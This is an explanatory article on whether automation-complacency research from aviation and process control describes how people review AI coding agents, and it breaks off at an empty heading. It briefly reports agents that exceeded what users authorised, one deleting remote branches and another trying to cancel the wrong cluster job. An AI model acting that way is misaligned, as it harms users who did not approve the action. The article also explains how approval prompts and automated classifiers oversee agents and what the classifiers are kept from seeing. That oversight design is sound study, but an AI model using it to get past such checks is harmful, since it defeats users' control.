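# Does complacency research on autopilots and process control describe how people review AI agents?

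## What does reviewing an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. The model itself only produces text, but a surrounding program treats some of that text as instructions. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format, for instance to read a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next request. A task may take three tool calls or several hundred, and nobody writes the sequence beforehand, which is the main difference between an agent and an ordinary script.

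Many people first meet agents as programming assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and edit files, run commands in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer) and reach the network, so they can also delete, overwrite and publish things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* contains examples adapted from the company's own incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In both cases the agent was working on the user's request but went beyond what the user had authorised, without any attack on the system.

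Makers of AI agents try to catch errors by having a person review the agent. In research on pilots and plant operators, complacency means roughly checking a reliable automated system less than a stated standard requires, with a measurable loss in performance. Whether the term fits people who use agents depends on what they do when they review, and "review" covers at least four activities.

### Four views of one task

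Take an invented case. A company's file server is nearly full, and an administrator tells an agent to free some space without losing customer data. The agent draws up a plan, that is, a list of the steps it intends to take:

1. List the largest folders.
2. Find old customer exports (files of customer records that somebody once pulled out of a database).
3. Copy them to the archive folder.
4. Check the copy against the originals.
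5. Delete the originals.
6. Report how much space is free.

A scheduled job empties the archive folder every Sunday, and nothing in the plan refers to it. Even if all six steps succeed, the exports will be gone on Monday.

In plan approval, a person accepts, edits or refuses the agent's proposed steps before it carries them out. The administrator can see all six lines, and they look sensible because the copy comes before the deletion, with a check in between. Refusing does little harm at this point, since the agent has changed nothing. But the text doesn't show the fault, so to find it the administrator has to already know about the Sunday job or think to ask what happens to files in that folder later.

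An action prompt requires the person to allow or refuse one pending action. Here the administrator sees the steps one at a time, as commands. The prompt that matters shows something like `rm -r exports/2023`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The command does exactly what it appears to do, but whether it is harmless depends on a copy the agent made a few prompts earlier and on what happens to that copy at the weekend, and the prompt shows neither.

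In live monitoring, the person watches an agent that continues unless interrupted. The administrator sees folder sizes, file names and the progress of the copy scroll past, then a message that the copy and originals match, then the deletion, perhaps a second later. This gives the administrator more information than a prompt does, but no pause in which to use it before the deletion.

Result review means checking the agent's work, or the record of its steps, after the agent has finished. The agent might correctly report that 400 gigabytes are free, that the exports are in the archive and that the copies match. If the administrator opens the archive on Thursday, the files will be there. Result review often comes too late to prevent harm, but here somebody who looks into how the archive works still has until Sunday to move the files.

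### Sheridan's five functions

Engineers spent decades studying people who oversee machines before language models existed. In what they call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. The idea owes most to Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the designers and commanders of air defence systems, traces it to a problem in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed having people on the ground decide what the craft should do and a computer on board work out the details and carry them out.

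The supervisor in such a system keeps five functions. Planning is deciding how to reach the overall goal. Teaching is giving the computer its instructions. Monitoring is dividing attention among the displays to check that the process is running properly. Intervening is giving new commands or taking over by hand when it is not. Learning is using experience to understand the process well enough to predict how it will behave in new situations. Hawley and colleagues explain that Sheridan arranged these functions in three nested loops. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring, intervening leads back to teaching because the computer now needs a new goal, and learning leads back to planning the next job.

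Plan approval belongs under planning, although Sheridan's supervisor makes the plan, whereas the administrator judges one that the agent wrote. Plan approval is also partly teaching, because the approved steps become the agent's instructions. Striking out step 5, for example, would clearly be teaching. Live monitoring falls under Sheridan's monitoring and, when the person interrupts the agent, under intervening.

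Action prompts fit the list less well. Refusing a command is an intervention, but Sheridan's supervisor intervenes because monitoring has found a problem, while a prompt halts the agent whether or not there is one. Action prompts fit better on his ten-level scale of automation, which runs from fully manual to fully autonomous. At the fifth level, the computer suggests one action and "executes that suggestion if the operator approves". At the sixth, the operator has only a limited time to veto the action before the computer executes it.

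Result review falls mainly under learning, because the administrator finds out what the agent does with a given kind of instruction and words the next one differently. The administrator also has to decide whether the job is done, which none of the five functions quite covers. An earlier version of the list, in Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), had a sixth function, which was to discover when the machine "fails or completes its task". The count of five is a convention, and it is reasonable to restore the sixth function when discussing the review of finished work.

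In Sheridan's older scheme, the supervisor's computer had two parts. One took commands and coordinated the machinery, like a production staff, and the other gave advice, like a research staff. Present AI agents do both jobs. This difference matters for every kind of review because the same model proposes the plan, carries it out and reports on how it went, so much of what the administrator knows about the server comes from the system under review.

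### Who reviews by default in late 2026

Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code started with action prompts. In the setting that Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and waits for the user's answer. A looser setting, acceptEdits, lets the agent edit, copy, move and delete files in its working directory without prompting. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather check the changes afterwards, so it is a setting for result review.

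Plan mode is the product's form of plan approval. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore, but normally makes no edits until the user has accepted a written plan. The user can send the plan back with comments, edit it in a text editor, or accept it. Accepting ordinarily either keeps a prompt for each later edit or switches the session to auto mode, which removes the routine prompts. An administrator who chooses auto mode approves the plan and gives up the prompt for the deletion with the same keystroke.

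In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second model that only allows or blocks actions, takes the person's place. Anthropic announced on 7 August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in this mode from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow within about a week for users on the same subscriptions. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in interactive terminal sessions and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and every cloud provider. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with the configuration for American health-data rules, and for runs without a person at the keyboard. In those runs, any action that needs approval fails unless the operator has arranged for it in advance. People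 who had already set a different default keep it.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, an area that the operating system walls off, and it mostly needs approval only to act outside it. Under the defaults described in *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, the agent can edit files and run commands freely within its workspace, but it has no network access and needs the user's permission to go beyond these limits. Calls to connected apps that the app's maker has labelled destructive always need approval. *Auto-review* describes an option, off by default at that date, that sends most of these requests to a separate reviewing agent without changing the sandbox's limits. OpenAI turns this option on in its own set-up, according to *Running Codex safely*.

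Automatic review interrupts people far less often than manual approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of the 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only 3 cases reached a person. The proportions will vary with the work and how the sandbox is set up.

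What happens on the file server under these settings depends on where the folders are. Suppose the agent's working directory contains the exports but not the archive. The table shows who decides whether each command runs.

| Setting | Copying to the archive | Deleting the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The administrator | The administrator |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | The administrator | Nobody |
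| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier | The classifier |
| Codex, free work in the workspace | The administrator | Nobody |
| Codex, the same with Auto-review | The reviewing agent | Nobody |

Under acceptEdits and the plain Codex setting, the administrator gets a prompt about the copy, which destroys nothing, but not about the deletion. This boundary makes sense for programming because version control, software that stores earlier states of the files, lets people inspect and undo changes. A folder of customer exports probably has no version control. OpenAI recommends a read-only setting for such folders, and with that setting the administrator would get a prompt for both commands.

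An automated reviewer might not find out about Sunday either. In the design that Anthropic described before the change of default, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers withhold the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and they withhold tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to arrive there. Anthropic has since supplied more context, such as the state of the code repository. The classifier might well block the deletion because it is irreversible. But in the original design, if the agent had opened the server's job schedule, the classifier would not have received its contents. OpenAI's reviewing agent receives relevant tool outputs and can also look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

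People are still the designated safeguard for cases the automated checks don't settle, including some where mistakes could do the most damage. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). Yet both companies have doubts about how people use their power to approve actions. Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of plans. Fewer prompts might help if the administrator approved the deletion out of habit, but not if they read the command carefully and had no way of knowing about the Sunday job. In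 that case, the missing fact would have to come from somewhere else.

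## What does complacency mean in autopilot and process-control research?

Accident investigators talked about complacency long before anyone measured it. In the 1970s it was already a category in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote the definition from the system's coding manual, "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition describes a state of mind, which flight recorders don't capture, so investigators have to infer complacency from evidence such as a missed warning.

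Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and defined complacency by behaviour rather than frame of mind. They found three features common to the competing definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this visibly affects performance, usually because the person misses a fault or notices it far too late.

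Each feature excludes some cases. A relaxed pilot who still looks at the instruments as often as the job requires isn't complacent, and neither is one who looks often enough but misses a fault that came and went between two looks. A plant operator who skips half the checks on a day when nothing breaks has been careless, but the third feature is absent. The second feature is hard to apply because someone has to set the standard for how often to look. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a missed fault doesn't show complacency until someone has worked out how often a good observer would have looked.

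### Four gauges and a joystick

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments that much of the later work starts from. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The 1992 report describes what appears to be the larger experiment, with 24 adults, in detail, including the timing of the faults.

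Each person had three tasks, in three windows on one screen. In the tracking task, the person used a joystick to keep a drifting target symbol in the centre. In the fuel task, the person kept two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. The third window showed four gauges for temperature and pressure, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. From time to time, a malfunction made a pointer wobble around a different position.

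The person tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand throughout, while the computer monitored the gauges. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the person did nothing, the fault ended ten seconds after it began.

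Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people, and 9 for the other half. For the other group, the number caught alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After ten blocks the experimenters shut the automation off, and for the last 20 minutes people had to catch every malfunction themselves.

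The instructions affect how to interpret the results. The experimenters told participants that the gauges would be automated, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also told participants that the automation was not completely reliable, and that they had to supervise it and catch what it missed.

The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next eleven blocks, the people with changeable automation caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation stopped altogether, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

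A person can miss most of the faults while still looking at the gauges every half-minute or so. For a rough calculation, suppose they glance at the gauges at regular intervals and recognise a displaced pointer at once. Since a fault lasts ten seconds, glancing every ten seconds would catch all of them, every 20 seconds about half, and every 40 seconds about a quarter. A person who also has to hold a joystick steady may not feel that they are neglecting the gauges.

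Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the constant group was not trading accuracy for speed. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand. The number of faults left to each person doesn't explain the gap either. Over the first ten blocks, the computer left 20 faults to each person in the constant group's high-reliability half, 70 to each in its low-reliability half, and 45 to each in the alternating group. If practice at catching faults explained the gap, the people with 70 would have done best, but they did not differ significantly from the people with 20.

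The other experiment removed the joystick and the fuel tanks, so people only had to watch the gauges. They detected the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This result is the most useful for deciding what complacency is, because if people missed failures simply out of boredom with watching reliable machinery, they should have missed them here too. Knowing that the computer was usually right was also not enough to make them miss its errors.

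All of this evidence is about live monitoring. Nobody asked the participants to approve anything, and the process continued whether or not they were looking.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people divide limited attention. A busy person moves attention from automated tasks to manual ones because a manual task gets visibly worse as soon as it is neglected, while an automated task usually doesn't. This can be a sensible strategy as long as the automation works. Their review found the effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it, which fits this explanation better than inexperience.

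Competing tasks make attention scarce, but experience with the automation explains why people neglect the gauges rather than the fuel tanks. Before the 1993 paper, the researchers had borrowed the idea of premature cognitive commitment from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person forms a view of a device on first meeting it, and similar encounters afterwards strengthen that view. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload all encourage this. Automation that behaves the same way in every block should therefore produce a fixed opinion, while automation that keeps changing should prevent one from forming. The researchers predicted that the two groups would perform similarly at first and then diverge, which is what happened.

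The 2010 model adds a feedback loop. A system's reliability and consistency, together with the person's attitude to technology, create a tendency to check less. Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the person's workload and other tasks. When it does, the person stops looking at the underlying information, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually the automation is right and nothing bad follows, which strengthens the tendency, though a failure that the person notices weakens it.

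A person has to notice the failure, though, and the flight simulation made that difficult. If neither the computer nor the person caught a fault, it went away within ten seconds and the "OK" light stayed green. Anybody who had largely stopped looking would have seen a computer that hardly ever failed, even if it missed 7 faults out of 16. This may be why the two halves of the constant group did equally badly, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. If so, "experienced reliability" has to mean the reliability a person has seen, which can be much higher than the true reliability.

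The people with changeable automation detected more faults, but their tracking and fuel management were not measurably worse. This doesn't fit easily with the attentional account, because paying more attention to the gauges might be expected to hurt the other tasks. They may have had attention to spare, or the difference may have been too small to detect with 24 people. The experiment recorded which faults people caught but not where they were looking, so it can't show whether they paid more attention to the gauges.

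### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers usually study it with decision aids, which warn or advise a person who then decides. It leads to omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which the person acts on wrong advice.

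Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, studying complacency in people who monitor a process and automation bias in people who take advice from an automated aid. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because attention is central to both. A pilot who doesn't look at a gauge because the display shows no alert has failed to check the underlying information, and so has an operator who accepts an aid's diagnosis without opening the readings behind it.

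The overlap is incomplete because some people do look at the readings, find that they contradict the aid, and give the aid more weight anyway. That is a bias in the strict sense, a mistake in weighing evidence the person already has, so more checking would not correct it. One has to know what the person looked at before a commission error to tell whether it came from this bias or from a failure to check.

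In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished complacency from automation bias by how an automated aid failed. Participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that worked correctly several times in a row. Then, without warning, it gave some of them wrong advice and others none. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than missing advice did, while missing advice mainly slowed them down. Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from wrong advice to automation bias and the harm from missing advice to complacency.

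Their labels don't map exactly onto the 2010 model, in which a person who accepts wrong advice unchecked may show both. In practice, though, an aid that gives no answer leaves a gap that a person may notice, whereas a wrong answer fills the gap. An AI agent that proposes a bad command is much more like the aid that gives a wrong answer than the one that gives none.

### From watching a process to verifying a diagnosis

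In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured complacency in process control in a different way. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system that ran by itself until something broke. An automated aid then offered a diagnosis and advice on how to deal with the fault. Participants could accept the diagnosis straight away or first check it against readings from the system.

The researchers knew how the simulated plant worked, so they could list the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. They measured complacency by the share of those readings a participant opened before accepting the diagnosis. For example, if confirming a leak takes four readings (a tank level, a flow and two pressures), a participant who opens only one has done a quarter of the necessary checking. The simulation records this whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

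The participants checked less than they needed to. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Not everyone who checked little made this commission error, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that complacency can lead to such errors but does not always do so.

They also tested a remedy by exposing some participants to rare failures of the aid during training. These participants later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly. The training significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The feedback loop in the 2010 model would predict this result, since the trainees had seen the aid fail before they had time to come to trust it.

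Such training has a narrow effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation, with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no better and made as many commission errors as before. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but it apparently did not occur to them that its diagnoses might also be wrong.

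In 2008, well before AI agents existed, researchers extended the term "complacency" beyond watching dials to cover how people check a machine's proposals. In the flight simulation, people monitored a continuous process, and a check meant looking at the right gauge within the right ten seconds. In the life-support simulation, a machine proposed something and the person decided how much evidence to examine before accepting it. This kind of verification resembles plan approval and action prompts more than it resembles live monitoring.

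The extension changed the definition as well as the setting. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey could call a participant complacent on a trial where the aid was right and nothing went wrong, because they had measured checking directly. The 2010 definition requires an effect on performance, so under it that participant had only taken a risk. Both definitions are defensible, but their figures aren't interchangeable. A finding that people open a third of the relevant readings, for example, doesn't show how many errors they let through.

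The measure also required knowing which readings settled each diagnosis. The researchers knew this because they had built the plant, and participants could open all of those readings. The administrator with the full file server in the earlier example has no list of what to check. Someone writing one might not think to include the Sunday job that empties the archive folder, even though it could be the most important item.

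### A label or an explanation?

Critics had already challenged the concept of complacency by the time of these process-control experiments. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, had a bad habit of adopting everyday ideas about the mind as if they were scientific. They called these ideas folk models, used complacency as their main example, and made three criticisms of such models.

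Dekker and Hollnagel make three criticisms of folk models such as complacency. First, a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into parts that somebody can measure. NASA's old definition, for example, explains complacency by self-satisfaction and lack of vigilance, which need explaining as much as complacency does. Second, no accident could show such a model to be false. If a pilot misses a warning, the investigator infers complacency from the miss and then cites complacency as the reason for it. Third, researchers apply these ideas to situations the original evidence never covered. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted the field to pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of what people do.

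Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to their critics in 2008, defending situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to come next), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports each construct, that the constructs are distinct from performance, and that evidence could prove claims about them false. Researchers, they said, can measure the constructs by observing behaviour, recording physiological signals and asking people, and can support the measurements with computational models.

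Complacency is not one of the three constructs they defend, so their argument doesn't automatically apply to it. It does apply where researchers have measured checking separately from the error that checking is supposed to prevent. The flight simulation meets that condition only moderately well, because the researchers measured detection and inferred attention from it. The life-support experiments meet it better, because the count of readings a participant opened was available before anyone knew whether that participant would make a mistake. A participant could check every reading and still make a mistake, or check none and avoid one.

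Parasuraman and colleagues predicted which group would do better and that the gap would widen with time, and the results could have gone the other way. The charge that nothing could refute the concept of complacency is therefore too strong for the experiments, but it is fair to much of the use of the word after accidents, when there is no comparison group and no record of where anybody was looking. *The danger of losing situation awareness* later extended the charge to Parasuraman and Manzey's own model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. The article recalls that some 15 years before that model, the psychologist John Flach warned against the circular reasoning of blaming complacency when a person loses track of events and then citing that loss as proof of complacency. An independent measure of checking avoids this problem, but few accident reports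 contain one.

Even researchers sympathetic to the concept accepted part of the complaint about labels. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but lacked a strong psychological theory of it. The paper supplies a connectionist model, in which a network of simple connected units represents the human operator. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. Because the network has no self-satisfaction, the old definition was wrong about what needed explaining if the network shows the same pattern as people. However, a model that fits known results still has to predict new ones.

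Despite the dispute, "complacency" is a reasonable name for a pattern of behaviour that researchers have measured, but it poorly explains why a particular person missed a particular fault. The explanation lies in competing demands on attention and in what people learn from a system that seldom visibly fails. Of the three criticisms, Dekker and Hollnagel's warning about overgeneralisation is the hardest to dismiss here. In the central experiment, adults watched four gauges on a 14-inch monitor for two hours in total, with faults that lasted ten seconds. That task is very different from reading a shell command with no time limit.

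### What the concept needs in order to apply

These experiments support calling someone complacent about an AI agent only if, among other things, the person can choose how much to check. In the flight simulation, people chose when to look at the gauges, and in the life-support simulation, they chose how many readings to open. An action prompt removes part of that choice because the agent waits for an answer, but the person can still decide how carefully to read before answering.

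A finding of complacency requires a standard for monitoring that doesn't depend on whether an error got through. The flight experiment compared groups of people with each other and with their own manual performance, while the life-support experiments used a list of necessary readings. The finding also requires measured failures, such as missed faults or accepted false diagnoses. A fast approval is not a failure in itself, since the person may have seen everything there was to see.

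Competing tasks and experienced reliability help explain complacency but are not part of its definition. In the attentional account, other work draws the person's attention away, and they have seen the system succeed often enough to expect it to succeed again. Someone on their first day with a new agent, with nothing else to do, could also check too little and let errors through. The definition would still fit that person, but the attentional account would not explain the error, and neither reducing their other work nor showing them a few failures in training would be an obvious remedy.

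## How does approving differ from monitoring?

In the flight simulation, people could stop looking at the gauges and keep steering, and the simulation continued as before. If someone ignores an action prompt, however, the agent is soon idle. The table compares a running process, such as that simulation or a chemical plant, with the four kinds of review.

| | Who sets the pace? | What happens if the person does nothing? | Does the person choose when to look? | What does the person compare? | Can the person still prevent the act? |
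|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | The process | It continues | Yes | Readings with their normal range | Not the fault, but often the damage |
| Live monitoring | The agent | It continues | Yes | The agent's steps with the task they set | Only by interrupting in time |
| Action prompt | The agent until it asks, then the person | The agent waits | They can delay but not skip it | One command with what they wanted and what has happened so far | Yes |
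| Plan approval | The person | The work doesn't start | They can delay but not skip it | A list of future steps with the goal and the circumstances | Yes, every step |
| Result review | The person | The result stands | Yes, and they may never look | Finished work, or the record of it, with the request | No, though they can undo some effects |

The type of review often changes during a single job. An administrator who accepts a plan and then lets the agent run without permission prompts has gone from approving the plan to monitoring the agent live, or to no review at all if they aren't watching.

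### Looking and examining

A person monitoring a system usually misses a fault by not looking at the right thing in time. This can hardly happen with an action prompt, because the program stops and makes the person look. An approver fails by agreeing to something without examining it. An investigator would want to know where a monitor was looking, and what an approver read, opened and worked out before answering.

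Inattention is also much safer in an approver than in a monitor, because the agent waits for an answer while a monitored process continues. But the approver wants the job done, and only approving the command gets it done. Approving takes a keystroke, while refusing usually means working out what the agent should do instead and telling it. Pilots have a similar problem. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written for the US Air Force, cites a study by Olson and the psychologist Nadine Sarter. More than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking over by hand.

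An approval step also changes the type of error people make. Olson notes that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer errors of commission (here, wrong control actions) and more errors of omission. Requiring approval turns some of those omissions back into commissions, because a pilot who would have overlooked an unwanted climb now authorises it. The aircraft climbs either way, but the approval step leaves a record of a human decision.

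Approvers may also be complacent, because they can choose how much to examine even though they can't choose when to look. The administrator who gets a prompt for `rm -r exports/2023` can approve it immediately, read the path, open the archive to see whether the copy is there, or find out what else affects that folder. Checking is optional, as it was in the life-support experiments, where people could accept a diagnosis without opening the readings behind it.

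*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea of complacency directly to approval. In two experiments for the US Army, participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while looking out for targets. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, which participants could accept or reject. To study complacent behaviour, the researchers reported how often participants accepted wrong suggestions.

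In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the program's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous encouraged complacency again. In the second, they also had information about the suggested route, and access to the reasoning made little difference. The effect of an explanation therefore seems to depend on what else an approver knows. However, a wrong acceptance alone doesn't show whether the person examined the suggestion. Wright and colleagues also timed the decisions, which helps somewhat, but a person who takes ten seconds to decide may spend them thinking about something else.

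Approvers can also examine the evidence properly and still agree to something wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compared people's accuracy before and after they received an automated face recognition system's answer. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure. The people who changed a correct answer to a wrong one had already looked at the faces, but they gave the system's answer too much weight, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

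### Consent and exception

The ten-level scale of automation, which separates approving from monitoring, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Up to the fourth level, the computer at most makes suggestions, and the person decides whether to act on them. At the fifth level, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes the action. From the seventh level upwards, the computer acts by itself and reports afterwards, if at all.

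The computer might propose the same action and give the person the same information at the fifth and sixth levels, but if the person doesn't respond, it waits at the fifth level and acts at the sixth. A person who falls asleep therefore holds up a good action at the fifth level and lets a bad one happen at the sixth.

In aviation, approving is called management by consent, where automation acts only after a person agrees, and monitoring is called management by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Most had some reason to want control, since 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at least once.

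An action prompt is management by consent for one action. Plan approval is consent to a whole batch, which the agent may then carry out under management by exception. Live monitoring also resembles management by exception, but it often gives the person less protection than Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level, where the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. If the deletion on the file server appears on screen only a second before it happens, or as it happens, the person has too little notice to veto it, and monitoring is closer to the seventh level, where the computer acts and then reports.

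Consent can improve performance as well as give people a feeling of control. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had each operator control several simulated drones searching for targets, and varied both the level of automation and the accuracy of its advice. Operators performed clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control. A plausible reason is that manual control left them too much to do, while management by exception gave them too little reason to follow what the drones were doing.

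*Teammates Instead of Tools* later compared operators working with drones at different levels of autonomy. Performance was significantly better, and stress and workload significantly lower, when the automation needed the operator's consent to act or acted unless the operator vetoed it than at the two lower levels, where people did more of the identification themselves. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, perhaps because the veto turned an active task into a supervisory one. One participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing".

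These results favour consent as a way of sharing work, but good performance over a whole mission doesn't show that people refuse bad proposals. If an aid is nearly always right, operators who agree quickly to everything will do well until it makes a serious mistake. An experiment has to include such mistakes to test whether consent protects against them.

### When pilots consent to the wrong thing

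In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, supervised by Sarter, Olson (1999) studied how pilots judged proposals. Each proposal started with a clearance, an instruction from air traffic control about matters such as altitude or route, which arrived as a digital message over a data link instead of by speech. Pilots had to decide whether to accept what the clearance asked for and how the aircraft's automation would carry it out.

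Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. A goal conflict exists when a clearance breaks another flight constraint or regulation, or when it makes no sense in the aircraft's current state, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance may be fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected or undesirable way. In their experiment, they also varied time pressure, display format (text or graphics), and gating, an arrangement for loading a clearance into the aircraft's computers.

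Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, so they could not make informed decisions about the proposed actions. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure also significantly reduced detection.

An example in Olson's review shows why an extra action is hard to notice. On the Boeing 757, a pilot can enter a new landing runway in the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route. The computer then deletes the altitude limits already set for the descent. This often makes sense, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to stay within those limits. Pilots often don't check for the deletion and don't notice it.

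Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check specific indications to confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. Suppose a pilot expects the runway to change and checks whether it has. The check would reveal the problem if the computer had failed to change the runway. But the runway has changed, so nothing prompts the pilot to look at the altitude limits and discover that they were deleted. The pilot would have to know that the deletion might happen, or the display would have to draw attention to it. Olson attributes the missed conflicts both to pilots being unable to form the right expectations and to the automation giving poor feedback about its goals and actions.

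The agent that tried to delete remote branches may similarly have done more than its user expected. An action prompt would at least have shown the user the command, but that helps only if the user can see the extra effect in the command's text. A command to delete a folder, for example, doesn't list the programs that still need it.

A pilot who confirms the runway but misses the altitude limits has done some checking. Calling that pilot complacent requires a standard that includes the altitude limits, and it matters whether anyone taught the pilot to check them. In the 1999 simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a flight management computer page containing the evidence of an error still failed to detect it. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers.

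Some of the other findings also fit complacency poorly. Low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts, whereas complacency would suggest too much trust in it. High trust in air traffic control also contributed, as one would expect if people check a trusted source less. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system. If exposure to reliable automation were the only cause, detection should keep getting worse with more hours. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten part of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

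Pilots whose clearances were loaded automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. Those who approved this clearance did not expect the aircraft to climb, so when it did, some reacted late or tried to find a fault in the autopilot, although it was following its instructions.

The effect of time pressure may not carry over to every action prompt. An aircraft keeps moving while a clearance goes unanswered, but a shell command can usually wait an hour. The face-matching study also found no statistically significant increase in failures to overturn system errors under high time pressure, but it included only two system errors at each level of pressure, so it could easily have missed an increase. The expectation problem probably carries over better, because an approver with unlimited time still doesn't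 know which unexpected effect to look for.

### Which conditions does each kind of review meet?

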